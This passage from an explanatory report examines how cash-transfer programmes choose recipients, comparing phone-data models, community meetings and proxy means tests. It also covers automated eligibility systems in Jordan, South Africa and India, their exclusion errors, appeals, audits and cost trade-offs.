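When the researchers compared each resident's two answers, CBT led by 27 percentage points on satisfaction and 35 on fairness, although it had done slightly worse at finding the poor.

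Few people understood how either programme chose recipients, especially the phone programme. The study prints ten randomly chosen respondents' answers to an open question about how each programme decided. None mentioned phone records. About seven knew that CBT used a meeting or the opinions of local people, although one of them thought the meeting involved a lottery. The households surveyed in 2023 had consented to the use of their phone data, but they may have forgotten this or not fully understood what they agreed to.

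People also preferred the method that had paid them. The researchers estimated how the gap between the two ratings varied with whether people had been paid, had attended a CBT meeting and remembered each programme. Adding up these estimates gives how much higher CBT was rated among people who remembered both programmes but did not attend a meeting. A negative number means that they rated the phone method higher.

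| Which payment the household received | CBT's lead on satisfaction | CBT's lead on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17 points | 33 points |
| CBT only | 51 points | 43 points |
| Phone-based only | −28 points | −13 points |

The top row is the most useful because most residents received neither payment. These residents still preferred CBT, so self-interest does not explain the whole gap.

### Which way the comparison leans

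Aiken and colleagues give four reasons for caution, and most of them probably favoured CBT.

The phone programme paid about $300 and CBT paid $9. (GiveDirectly puts the phone payment at 15,000 taka, or $136, about half the study's figure but still many times the CBT payment.) The larger payment should lead recipients to rate the method more favourably, which would raise the phone programme's score. But it should also make missing out more upsetting, and about four-fifths of households missed out, so the difference in payments probably favoured CBT overall.

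The phone payments had arrived nine months before the survey and the CBT payments two months before. Resentment may fade over nine months, but memory fades too, and people who remembered the phone programme rated it more favourably relative to CBT. Some people also seem to have rated a programme they could not remember, since the analysis uses 2,026 of a possible 2,200 ratings even though respondents did not recall the programme in roughly 400 cases.

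The researchers told people almost nothing about how the phone method worked, whereas CBT included a meeting. This surely favoured CBT, and people who attended a meeting preferred CBT by a further 15 points on satisfaction. It is hard to call this purely a bias, since the meeting is part of CBT. But a phone programme could give people a much better explanation than this one did. GiveDirectly says it avoided in-person outreach to test a fully remote model, and concluded that trust "still travels fastest through people". Its account quotes a recipient who found the process fair and simple. This is weak evidence, because recipients usually approve and the charity chose the quotation.

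Finally, the researchers did not assign the methods at random. Every neighbourhood in the survey received the phone-based payment first and the CBT payment second, so differences in opinion could reflect the order rather than the method. People who had missed the first payment may have welcomed a second chance, which would again bias the results towards CBT.

The interviews had two more problems. Interviewers always asked about the phone programme first, and they described CBT as a programme "run by our survey firm". If the interviewers worked for that firm, some respondents may have spoken well of CBT out of politeness.

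### Phone records and privacy in rural Togo

Low satisfaction with a phone-based programme could mean that people dislike the use of their phone records. The best evidence on this comes from Togo. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 124 villagers between January 2021 and April 2023. Its findings on privacy come mainly from 32 people in three villages. Of these, 15 had received money from Novissi, 13 had registered without receiving any, and four had never registered. Most were farmers, and none had studied beyond middle school.

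The researchers had to change their method twice because people knew so little about phone records. In the first interviews, some participants thought phone companies kept the content of calls and texts, and some were confused about how precisely the records showed their location. The team then made picture cards showing what the companies do record. People understood the cards, but many could not imagine a good or bad use for the data. In the final round, the researchers began by asking what people would not want others to know, and later read out short stories about how the government might use phone records.

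The 32 participants worried mostly that people close to them would learn about their finances. Fourteen said this could bring shame, nine feared jealousy, and six feared losing control of their money, usually to a husband or wife. One woman who had been unable to feed her family for three days had told only her brother-in-law. Others hid good fortune because they feared a jealous neighbour might use witchcraft against them.

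Of the 15 people who discussed phone records, 11 worried mainly about relatives and neighbours seeing the data, and much less about the government. They considered mobile money balances and transfers the most sensitive data. One man did not want his village to see his transfers but was content for the government to have them, because "they can't envy me". Only one participant, a man of 60, described the phone as a means of surveillance that left its owner "nowhere to hide".

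All thirteen people who heard the stories accepted using phone records to give money to the poorest, but rejected using them to force poor people to work or to punish people for not practising a religion. Ten doubted that the records would be accurate. One woman pointed out that the money in someone's account may belong to somebody else. For these villagers, then, the chance of being wrongly excluded mattered more than the loss of privacy.

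These results deserve some caution. Participants often assumed at first that the interviewers came from Novissi, which gave them a reason to describe the government as a helpful provider. Village officials helped recruit participants, many interviews took place in public, and the researchers did not ask about political views. Two of the five researchers had also helped design Novissi's phone model. The findings can show what some villagers fear, but not how many Togolese would agree to the use of their records. They are also not a substitute for consent, which Novissi did not seek from most of the subscribers it scored.

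The interviews also raise a problem for CBT, although Kahn and colleagues did not ask about it. A community meeting ranks families in front of the people from whom these villagers hide their hardship. Neighbours cannot take account of hunger they don't know about, so shame may cause exclusion errors. Hiding hardship may also be one reason why Trachtman and colleagues found that neighbours in Java knew little about temporary shocks. Phone programmes can expose people too. Novissi sent unsuccessful applicants their result by text message, which anyone sharing the phone could read.

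### Damage from lists that people think are wrong

Anger over who was selected can hurt people well after the payments arrive. Cameron and Shah (2014), in *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime?*, studied a cash transfer programme in Indonesia and found that poor targeting led to more crime within communities and less participation in community groups. The targeting errors were not random, so places with more of them may also have had weaker local government, which could raise crime for other reasons. The result is still consistent with other research, including the boycotts of recipients in Chad. Indonesian media continue to report jealousy and protests over unfair distribution, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Who gets help and why*.

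Such harm depends on the errors people notice, which may differ from those a consumption survey would find. Neighbours readily notice when a comfortable family receives $300 but may not notice when a poor, isolated family receives nothing. When nobody knows the eligibility rule, even a correct payment can look like favouritism or luck. In Polity's *Anti-poverty programmes can change how people see the state and each other* (2026), Katrina Kosec and Cecilia Hyunjung Mo argue that clear eligibility rules tend to build political trust, and they count opaque targeting as bad delivery.

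### Whether acceptance says anything about errors

Overall satisfaction is a poor guide to exclusion error. Suppose that every recipient approves of the process and so does a third of everyone else. With a quota of 21%:

approval = 0.21 + (0.79 × 1/3) = 47%

Approval is 47% whether the programme found half of the poor or a quarter of them. It would rise if the budget grew, even if the ranking got worse.

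In field studies in Bangladesh and Indonesia, residents were happier with community-based targeting (CBT), although it was no better than the alternative at finding the poor. Complaints can also mislead. In Niger, non-recipients in the villages that used a proxy means test (PMT) complained more about payments to better-off people, even though recipients there were poorer.

Specific questions are more informative. If residents name a family that they think the programme should have included, an official can visit the family to check. These names could reveal a fault in the formula, such as a penalty for owning a broken motorbike, but they would be biased towards well-known households. In Bangladesh, where the phone model favoured less well-known households, some payments that residents considered mistakes may have gone to poor people whom the meetings overlooked.

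Acceptance still matters for its own sake, and it can affect exclusion, since poor people who distrust a programme may not apply. Governments therefore have good reason to measure both acceptance and accuracy, as long as they don't substitute one for the other.

### Testing whether explanations help

Explaining algorithmic selection might be the cheapest way to make it more acceptable, but explaining it clearly is hard. GiveDirectly says that recipients found its first, factual explanation of how it used phone data and AI hard to understand.

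*The impact of eligibility explanations on satisfaction with cash transfer programs*, a randomised trial set in GiveDirectly's programmes and scheduled for June to August 2026, could show what a better explanation achieves. It assigns explanations of the eligibility criteria to individuals at random. Its main outcomes are understanding, satisfaction, perceived fairness and accuracy, dignity, and social cohesion. The registry entry lists the trial as "in development" and contains no findings. Assigning explanations to individuals is efficient, but if people who receive an explanation pass it on to their neighbours, the two groups will look more alike and the trial will understate the effect.

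A larger experiment registered in Italy, *Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support*, uses a voucher scenario with about 12,000 people. It measures how many lottery tickets they would give up for an explanation, an appeal or an independent audit. This is a better test than asking whether people like transparency, because they have to give something up for it. But the participants are not poor applicants waiting for a real payment, and *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a warning that hypothetical scenarios alone can miss important complications.

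Neither design would settle whether people accept a phone model as readily as a community meeting. To find out, researchers would have to assign whole villages at random to one method or the other, with the same quota, payment and timing. They would also have to give half of the villages under each method a full explanation of how selection works. Otherwise, as in Bangladesh, they could not tell whether people disliked the algorithm or the lack of explanation.

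Such a trial would need to be large. To detect a difference between 45% and 55% approval, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the number of interviews in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.10² = 388

Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so each extra interview in the same village adds less information. With 10 interviews per village and an assumed correlation of 0.1 between neighbours' answers, the number of interviews needed rises by a factor of 1 + (9 × 0.1) = 1.9, to about 740 in 74 villages. Four groups of this size would take nearly 300 villages.

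Researchers should interview people without phones and people who never applied, and report the results separately for recipients and non-recipients. They should also measure the same households' consumption before selection, to show whether the people who call a list unfair are the poor people it missed. The interviewers should come from outside the organisation that made the selection and speak to people in private, because families who hide their hunger from neighbours are unlikely to mention it in front of them.

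## Audits, complaints and court rulings on systems in use

Governments that use software to choose recipients rarely publish its exclusion error. Most evidence of mistakes comes from people who lost out and reaches the public through journalists, campaign groups and courts. The software also does different jobs in different places.

| System | How it decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Takaful, Jordan | A weighted formula ranks applicants on 57 indicators | Began in 2019 |
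| Social Relief of Distress grant, South Africa | Software checks databases and bank deposits against a fixed income limit | Began in 2020 |
| Samagra Vedika, Telangana, India | Machine learning links records from different databases, which officials use to judge eligibility | In use since 2016 |
| DTSEN, Indonesia | A single national registry classifies households by estimated welfare | In use |
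| Family Score, Andhra Pradesh, India | Several AI models together estimate a household's living conditions from government data | Demonstrated in September 2026 |

### Jordan's ranking formula

Jordan's National Aid Fund runs Takaful with World Bank financing and pays households 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. Applicants fill in a questionnaire, and the fund adds records from 37 government agencies. Households cannot qualify if their car is under five years old or their business is worth 3,000 dinars ($4,231) or more. A formula modelled on the PMT ranks the remaining eligible households, and the fund pays the poorest until the places run out.

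The most detailed outside study is Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), which reports that more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022. At least 70% of applicants therefore had to miss out, but this doesn't show how many of them were poor. The same study cites the International Labour Organization's finding that Jordan's social assistance schemes, including Takaful, reached fewer than 10% of households and less than a third of the officially poor. That is an exclusion error of more than 67%, much of which the budget made unavoidable. Taking coverage as 10%, the lowest possible error depends on which official poverty rate applies:

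at the 2018 rate of 15.7%: 1 − (10 ÷ 15.7) = 36%

at the early 2022 rate of 24.1%: 1 − (10 ÷ 24.1) = 59%

The rest combines ranking mistakes with poor people who never applied, and these figures cannot separate the two.

Human Rights Watch looked for ranking mistakes by carrying out 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 45 of them with people who had applied to Takaful or for aid they did not specify. It found several ways the formula could make a poor family look better off than it was.

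The formula treats high electricity use as a sign of wealth. In a 2020 study in Amman, almost 75% of the low-to-middle-income households surveyed lived in badly insulated flats, which cost more to heat. Nearly everyone whom Human Rights Watch asked about electricity was using 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300. These families may well have lost places because of this indicator. But an indicator can misjudge some families and still improve the ranking overall, and only a test against measured household consumption would show whether dropping this one would reduce exclusion errors.

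The rule on declared spending is harder to defend. The fund accepts an application only if declared expenses are no more than about 20% above declared income. Suppose a family earns 200 dinars a month and spends 320, with relatives covering the gap. To submit the form, it must understate its spending or declare an income of about 267 dinars (320 ÷ 1.2). If it overstates its income and that figure exceeds the formula's estimate, the fund uses the false figure to rank the family. The fund says it introduced the limit because many applicants were declaring no income and high expenses. One man earning 250 dinars at a coffee shop got his application accepted by lowering the expenses he declared.

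A third fault is in who counts as a household member, which better weights would not correct. The formula favours large families but counts only Jordanian members, and Jordanian women cannot pass their citizenship to their children on equal terms with men. A woman with a foreign husband and four children therefore counts as a household of one.

The fund replied that, apart from newer cars and larger businesses, no single indicator excludes a household. It refused to publish the full list of indicators and their weights, which it said were "constantly changing". It also pointed to its 68 branches and 290 registration centres, where people can get help applying. The World Bank called Takaful one of the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty programmes in Jordan. This assessment concerns where the money goes and doesn't measure how many poor people receive none. The Bank added that it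 was helping the fund refine the formula and expected to release an evaluation in July 2023.

Human Rights Watch asked Jordan's government to publish its past findings on exclusion errors and the reasons for them. The group also wants to replace the ranking formula with benefits for whole categories of people, such as all children, so it is not a neutral judge of the formula. Supporters of the formula need the error rates just as much, so the case for publishing them doesn't depend on the group's view.

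### South Africa's automated income checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults aged 18 to 59 whose income is below R624. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks the names of online applicants against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also asks the banks how much money each applicant received that month, and refuses anyone who received more than R624. The regulations call this a "proxy means test", although it uses no learned model or weighted formula and does not predict consumption from household facts.

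In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found the rules behind these checks unconstitutional and invalid. The judge recorded as undisputed that SASSA approved 8.3 million of the 14 million people who applied in March 2023 (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). SASSA therefore turned away 5.7 million applicants, or 41%.

Twala did not establish how many of the 5.7 million were eligible. The claimants, the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) think tank and the campaign group #PayTheGrants, cited a 2021 report by a university research unit, which estimated that the system wrongly refused 35% of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. If that was right, almost every refusal at the time may have been a mistake. But the researchers inferred the rate without checking any refused applicants. Officials had told them that the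 unemployment data were one to two years old, and many people lose or find work in that time. The estimate also predates the 2022 regulations, which gave the bank check priority over the databases. At the appeal, the claimants put wrongful exclusion at 33%, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026).

The judgment contains enough information to calculate a minimum exclusion error, because the government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify.

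| Group, March 2023 | Millions of people |
|---|---|
| Eligible, by the government's estimate | 18.3 |
| Applied | 14.0 |
| Approved | 8.3 |
| Turned away | 5.7 |
| Eligible but did not apply | at least 4.3 |

The exclusion error was at least 1 − (8.3 ÷ 18.3) = 55%, even if every approved applicant was eligible. The parties also agreed that 10–15% of approved applicants did not receive their money each month, which raises the minimum to about 60%.

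Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stay on a list after they have stopped receiving money from that source. The state argued that applicants should keep their own details up to date, which Twala called absurd, since the databases belong to the government. The bank check counted every deposit as income, including one-off gifts and money held for somebody else. Twala agreed that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud but found that these excluded people entitled to the grant, and that the state was using them to save money. The judge's order also required SASSA to accept applications at its offices, allowed new evidence on appeal, and required the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit.

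The judge could rule without an error rate because he or she had only to decide whether the method was reasonable, and the state had not answered refused applicants' sworn statements about how the checks had excluded them.

The National Treasury, which led the defence, argued that no other method could show individual income as reliably as the bank check. It also warned about cost. If irregular deposits stopped counting as income, it said, spending on the grant could reach R60 billion a year. (The judgment gives this figure both as the new total and as the increase.) Taking it as the total, and comparing it with the R33.6 billion budgeted for 2024/25, gives the number of extra people the money would cover:

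(60 − 33.6) billion ÷ (370 × 12) = 5.9 million

By the state's upper estimate, about 6 million more people would qualify if irregular deposits did not count. Twala considered the state's costings highly speculative, so this figure is a rough indication at best.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the judges asked why people too poor to buy a phone had to apply online. Counsel for SASSA answered that the system held about 15 million people and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". Counsel acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude applicants, but said those applicants could appeal and have the information corrected.

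The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant to March 2028. IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) alleges that the Treasury has pressed SASSA to apply the same checks to grants for children, disabled people and older people. IEJ is a party to the case, but if its allegation is correct, the checks are spreading before anyone has measured their errors.

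### Matching records in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana uses machine learning to decide which records belong to the same person. Officials there previously confirmed eligibility through home visits and paper documents. In 2016 the state began giving them Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from several government databases into a profile of each family.

Amnesty International (2024) examined the technique, called entity resolution, in a technical explainer. Such software generally compares details like names and addresses, scores how similar two records are, and links them if the score is high enough. A low threshold catches more people who hide assets under a variant of their name, but it also wrongly links more records that belong to different people. Reporters found that the system had attached assets such as cars to the wrong people, who then lost their benefits.

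One of those cut off was a woman named Bee, whose family the census listed as below the poverty line. That status entitled the couple to up to 12 kilograms of rice a month at 1 rupee a kilogram, against a market price of about 40, according to the reporters' investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center. Losing the subsidized rice cost them up to 468 rupees ($5.60) a month. Bee's case reached India's Supreme Court. She and at least four other women also went to the state's High Court. In November 2023 that court found two of the petitioners eligible, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. The women still had to wait for the state to issue new ration cards.

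In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, a Telangana official dismissed the investigation as having found "a single case" of a genuine applicant being excluded. The official said staff make personal checks when the system misses a genuine beneficiary, and that its efficiency rate had risen from 84%. That rate seems to describe how well the system spots fraudulent applications, so it is of little use for estimating how often genuine applicants are excluded. South First's headline gives 2 million deleted names. If only 1% of those deletions were mistakes, 20,000 people would have wrongly lost their rations.

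The state has made one other claim about accuracy. In 2019 a senior official said the system could find a named person's digital records "at about 96% accuracy", according to HuffPost India (2020). Even if that is right, it is not an exclusion error, because eligibility depends on the records of a whole family. Suppose each person's file is correct 96% of the time and mistakes are independent. For a family of seven like the one in the earlier examples:

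0.96⁷ = 0.75

A quarter of such families would have at least one wrong file. Only some of the mistakes would make a family look richer, so fewer than a quarter would lose aid. But the errors probably fall mostly on people with common names or names that can be spelled several ways, which an average accuracy figure does not show.

In the Indian state of Haryana, a family database marked living people as dead (Rebelo, 2025, *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*). A better poverty model would not prevent this kind of exclusion, because these people disappear from the list before anyone estimates how poor they are.

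### Indonesia's registry and the Family Score

Indonesia now classifies households using a single social and economic registry, known as DTSEN. In 2026, households it had misclassified complained publicly. Maharda (2026), in *Getting social assistance targeting right*, argues that the complaints are a reason to refine the system rather than abandon it.

The complaints alone can't settle that, because replacing any list produces complaints even when the new one is better. Suppose a programme with a fixed quota adopts a new ranking that removes 40 families and adds 40 others. If 30 of the added families are poor and only 10 of the removed families were, the programme reaches 20 more poor families. The 10 poor families it dropped have good reason to complain, the other 30 may complain as well, and the 40 added families have no reason to. A government could test Maharda's view by measuring consumption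 in a sample of households and comparing the exclusion errors of the old and new classifications.

Of the five systems, the Family Score uses machine learning most ambitiously and has the least evidence about its errors. The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur developed it with the government of Andhra Pradesh, Telangana's neighbour. The institute says its combination of AI models can judge households' living conditions better than conventional surveys, at little extra cost, according to Rediff's *How IIT-Kanpur's AI System Can Revolutionise Welfare Delivery* (2026). The institute does not appear to have published an exclusion error, a quota, or the standard of poverty it used.

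The most important omission is the standard the institute used to measure accuracy, because no model can beat a survey that itself serves as the standard. The institute's claim makes sense only if it compared both its models and an ordinary survey with a more accurate measure, such as long consumption interviews or careful home visits. Andhra Pradesh would also need to know how the models perform for families with few government records and for families whose records the state has mixed up with someone else's. The models could be very accurate on average for well-documented households and still fail the people who are hardest to find.

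### What complaints and appeals leave out

South Africa's figures for 2022 show how misleading refusals can be. That April, new regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and allowed only online applications. The numbers below, from before and after the change, come from the judgment, except for refusals and the approval rate, which are calculated from them.

| | March 2022 | April 2022 |
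|---|---|---|
| Applications | 15.8 million | 8.1 million |
| Approvals | 10.9 million | 5.6 million |
| Refusals | 4.9 million | 2.5 million |
| Approval rate | 69% | 69% |

The number of people approved fell by 5.3 million, largely because millions had stopped applying. Refusals halved and the approval rate stayed the same, so neither figure revealed the drop. A court settlement later raised the limit to R624.

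People who never apply have no decision to contest. In Togo's Novissi programme, about 40% of poor phone users never tried to register. Applying can also cost money. One Jordanian applicant, whose phone loaded the Takaful site too slowly, spent 5 dinars ($7) on bus fare and a shop's fee to apply, before knowing whether he would get anything.

To challenge a refusal, applicants must learn the reason for it, know that they can appeal, and manage to file the appeal. Takaful tells unsuccessful applicants that they are "not among the poorest", which gives them no fact to dispute. South Africa accepted appeals only online, so people who had needed help to apply needed help again to appeal.

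An appeals process must also be able to detect mistakes. South Africa's regulations did not let people submit evidence on appeal that was missing from their original application. If a database wrongly listed someone as employed, an appeal without new evidence was likely to repeat the error. The claimants told the appeal court that 99% of appeals failed, which they called a "massive red flag". Appeals could fail this often because errors went uncorrected or because most refusals were correct. Since the rule excluded new evidence, the failure rate does not support either side.

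A rough calculation shows how few mistakes such a process can record. It uses the claimants' disputed figures for wrongful refusals and failed appeals, plus an invented assumption that one in ten wrongly refused people appeals:

4.5 million wrongly refused × 0.10 who appeal × 0.01 who succeed = 4,500

The official record would show one mistake in every thousand.

Complaints also come from an unrepresentative group. People with a phone, some schooling or a campaign group nearby are more likely to complain, and some complainants were never eligible. If every successful appeal was decided correctly, the number of successful appeals is a minimum count of wrongful refusals, but it doesn't indicate the maximum.

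Complaints are much better at revealing how a system fails. One proven case can show that deposits held for a relative count as income, or that the software can attach a stranger's car to a family. Officials can then look for everyone with the same problem. They can also change the design, as Jordan's fund did when it stopped using the ranking to set payment amounts after people complained that they were arbitrary and confusing.

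### Auditing refused applicants

To find out how often a system refuses eligible people, an agency has to investigate refused applicants who did not complain. It would draw a random sample of refusals and send interviewers who had no part in the original decisions to check whether each person met the programme's conditions. In South Africa, the interviewers would need to find out each person's actual income in the month of the decision, because income measured six months later would not distinguish wrong refusals from later changes in income.

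Suppose SASSA had audited 1,000 of the people it refused in March 2023 and found that 400 were eligible, and had audited 1,000 approvals and found 800 eligible. Both results are invented. Applied to everyone who applied, they would give:

wrongly refused = 5.7 million × 0.40 = 2.28 million

rightly approved = 8.3 million × 0.80 = 6.64 million

exclusion error among applicants = 2.28 ÷ (2.28 + 6.64) = 26%

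A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points here, so the true number of wrongful refusals would probably be between 2.1 and 2.5 million. That is far more precise than anything either side gave the court. The agency could also sample each reason for refusal separately to see whether the tax records, the student aid list or the bank check caused the most mistakes.

This audit would still miss most of the people left out, because about 9.4 million eligible people in this example did not apply. With 18.3 million eligible, the exclusion error for the whole population is 1 − (6.64 ÷ 18.3) = 64%. Counting the people who did not apply requires a general population survey with questions about both income and the grant.

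Jordan's programme needs a different comparison, because it refuses many poor households for lack of places. Auditors would have to measure the consumption of refused and accepted households, then count the refused households that were poorer than those that received money.

The Supreme Court has already directed Telangana to verify cases in the field. Rights groups want the state to carry out those directions, audit Samagra Vedika and restore benefits to people it wrongly excluded, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop illegal unified card plan*. Field checks would yield an error rate if the state chose cases at random from all the cards it had cancelled. Visiting only people who asked for a review would help them but show little about the other cancellations.

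Tests before launch cannot replace audits of systems in use, because records go out of date and matching errors may appear only once real applicants enter the system. Auditors need the list of decisions and access to the people concerned, but not the formula itself, so a government that keeps its formula confidential could still publish how many eligible people it had turned away.

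## Weighing accuracy against screening costs and wider coverage

The more a programme spends on finding poor people, the less it has to give them. A proxy means test (PMT) usually misses fewer poor households than a model based on phone data, but it requires an interview with every candidate. A government with a small budget might therefore do more good with a cheaper, less accurate method and larger payments. It could also use the interview money to pay more people, or stop selecting and pay everyone. Recall, the share of poor households that a method selects, is not enough to choose between these options because it doesn't measure what each method costs or how much each household receives.

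### Putting a value on each payment

Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, compared narrow and universal programmes using a model of how much a payment is worth to whoever receives it. Aiken and colleagues adapted the model to compare selection methods that cost different amounts. It gives each household a level of well-being, or utility, that depends only on its consumption, c:

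utility = c^(1 − σ) ÷ (1 − σ)

Economists call this utility with constant relative risk aversion. The exponent σ (sigma) sets how quickly the value of extra money falls as a household gets richer. Both papers use σ = 3, which makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much to someone on $2 a day as to someone on $4. At σ = 1 it would be worth twice as much, and at σ = 0 the same. Choosing σ is a moral judgement, like choosing the exponent ε in the weights that Leite and Kanth describe.

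Every selected household receives the same amount:

payment = (total budget − screening cost) ÷ number of recipients

The model adds up the utility of all households, including those that receive nothing. It then compares the increase with what the programme would achieve if it knew the true ranking at no cost:

relative gain = (utility with the method − utility with no programme) ÷ (utility with free, perfect selection − utility with no programme)

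Suppose four households consume $1, $2, $3 and $4 per person per day, and a programme can raise one of them by $1 a day.

| Household paid | Increase in utility | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| The one on $1 | 0.375 | 100% |
| The one on $2 | 0.069 | 19% |
| The one on $3 | 0.024 | 6% |
| The one on $4 | 0.011 | 3% |

A lottery would achieve 32% on average. If screening used a fifth of the money but found the poorest household, the remaining $0.80 a day would still achieve 92%. With σ = 3, paying the wrong household usually does far more harm than paying the right one a bit less.

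### Opposite results in Bangladesh and Togo

In Bangladesh, the PMT and the phone model both needed the consumption survey, which cost $46,600. The PMT also needed an interview of about 15 minutes, which cost $1.25 per household, plus $6,300 for training and equipment. For 100,000 households, the total came to $177,900 for the PMT and $46,600 for the phone model. The table shows what each method would have achieved with a budget of $5 million in each country.

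| | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Households screened | 100,000 | 207,000 |
| Share of households paid | 21% | 29% |
| Payment with PMT | $229 | $78 |
| Payment with phone model | $236 | $82 |
| Relative gain, PMT | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Relative gain, phone model | 45.1% | 68.1% |
| Relative gain, lottery | 32.6% | 34.9% |

The Bangladesh payments are below the $300 that the programme reportedly paid because the model divides $5 million among 21,000 households. The PMT is clearly the better choice there, since the phone model would add only $7 to each payment and would identify 32% of the poor instead of 52%. Community-based targeting (CBT) achieved 38.8% and cost $2.33 per household plus $19,300, so it was both more expensive and less accurate than the phone model.

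In Togo, the phone model comes out slightly ahead. The same budget had to cover twice as many households, and the phone model's recall was closer to the PMT's, at 50% against 63%. Aiken and colleagues also point to a higher interview cost in Togo, $4.00 per household. However, the total they give for PMT screening, $311,650, matches a cost of $1.25:

207,000 × $1.25 + $6,300 + $46,600 = $311,650

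At a screening cost of $1.25, PMT recipients get about 5% less than phone recipients. That difference could lower the PMT's relative gain by at most about 4 percentage points, so it could explain the reversal only if the two methods were almost equally good before costs, despite the gap in recall. A cost of $4.00 would reduce the PMT payment to about $69, which would explain the reversal more easily.

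The phone model leads the PMT by 2.4 points, but the PMT would probably lead if the third of Togolese households without usable phone records were counted as missed.

### Budget per household screened

Scoring one more household costs almost nothing with phone data, while a PMT needs another interview. The choice therefore depends mainly on the programme's budget per household it has to screen. Below a certain amount per household, the phone model does more good. Aiken and colleagues calculated this threshold using each country's accuracy results and two interview costs, the $1.25 they paid in Bangladesh and the $4.00 median in published studies.

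| Accuracy results from | PMT costs $1.25 | PMT costs $4.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $4 | $15 |
| Togo | $31 | $51 |

If each interview costs $4.00, the PMT is worth using with the Bangladesh results even when interviews take 27% of the budget (4 ÷ 15), but with the Togo results only if they take less than about 8% (4 ÷ 51).

The researchers then applied the $15 and $51 thresholds to 95 countries, using social assistance budgets from 2015 to 2021 in a World Bank database. In 66 countries, including Indonesia, India and Brazil, the budget was above $51 per household, so the PMT was the better choice on either threshold. In 10 countries, including Madagascar and Tanzania, it was below $15, so the phone model was the better choice. The other 19, including Kenya and Ethiopia, fell in between, and the better choice there depends on whether phone data would work as well as in Togo. The paper's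 headline figure, that phone targeting would be best for up to 30% of countries' programmes, includes both the 10 and the 19.

Which group a country falls into depends on the price of an interview. If a PMT costs $1.25, the thresholds are $4 and $31. With the same budgets, 76 countries then fall in the PMT group, 7 in the phone group and 12 in between.

It also assumes that a government screens every household once and uses the results for its whole social assistance budget. In Bangladesh, a typical single programme has only $0.73 to $7.59 for each of the country's 41 million households, which favours the phone model if the programme has to pay for its own interviews. The paper's two sources give a whole budget of $46 or $71 per household, one below and one above the $51 threshold. A shared social registry strengthens the case for a PMT because several programmes can split the cost of interviews.

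More accurate phone models would also raise the threshold. In a simulation using Bangladesh's data and a PMT costing $4.00, the threshold rose from $15 to $40 when the phone model's Spearman correlation increased from 0.2 to 0.4, and it exceeded $100 at a correlation of 0.5.

### Costs and benefits outside the model

The phone method probably costs more than the $46,600 in the model, which covers only the consumption survey. That figure excludes the researchers' time and the census that collected households' phone numbers, although the study uses the cost of that same census as the cost of a PMT. If the phone programme also had to pay for the census, it would save almost nothing, and the PMT would be the better choice in Bangladesh at almost any budget. The phone method does save money where people register themselves by phone, as in Togo, but the programme then misses those who never register.

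Screening also takes people's time. Valuing that time at local earnings adds about 9% to the cost of a PMT and 94% to the cost of CBT, where households attend a community meeting.

The model treats the programme as a single payment made soon after screening. Most governments use one round of interviews for several years, so a $4.00 interview that lasts three years costs about $1.33 a year, close to the cheaper case in the table. But accuracy falls as the data get older.

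Equal payments are realistic, since most programmes make them, but they may not be the best use of predictions. In Yamin's simulations, a better payment rule helped more than a better model and needed no new data. Ordinary regression achieved 14.6% of the gain possible with perfect information, and 24.5% when payments allowed for the uncertainty of each prediction. Switching to XGBoost without that allowance achieved 20.7%. These percentages are not comparable with those for Bangladesh and Togo because Yamin uses a different measure of benefit, which also penalises lifting people above the poverty line.

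In the model, a family that spent a day applying and was turned away by mistake counts the same as one that never heard of the programme. The model also leaves out people's opinions of the targeting method, which strongly favoured CBT in Bangladesh, and the cost of hearing appeals. The countries where phone targeting looks best are also the least able to afford appeals to correct its mistakes. If one household in ten appealed and each home visit cost $5, appeals would cost $0.50 per household screened, or 16% of a budget like Madagascar's $3.14 per household.

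### A better model or more places

A government with extra money could improve its predictions or pay more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* shows when each helps more, assuming that predictions and true outcomes both follow bell curves. Better prediction helps most when a model explains almost none of the variation in outcomes (R²) or almost all of it. Between those extremes, if there are no more places than people in need, adding places for 1% of the population reaches more people in need than raising R² by one percentage point.

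The paper's formula fits the Bangladesh PMT well. With an R² of 0.38 and places for the poorest 21%, it gives a recall of 52%, the same as the researchers measured. The formula can therefore give a rough idea of what each improvement would achieve among 1,000 households, 210 of them poor:

- With 50 more places, recall rises to about 59%, and the programme reaches about 16 more poor households.
- With an R² of 0.43, recall rises to about 54%, and the programme reaches about 5 more.

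Only a third of the extra places go to poor households, because the PMT has already selected those that look poorest.

Including costs changes the comparison. At $229 each, the 50 extra payments cost $11,450, but reaching 5 more poor households takes only about 16 extra payments, or around $3,700. Raising R² by five points is therefore the cheaper way to reach those 5 households if it costs less than about $3.70 per household screened. Asking a few more questions might cost less than that. Using a more flexible algorithm would be cheaper still, but it did not help in Bangladesh.

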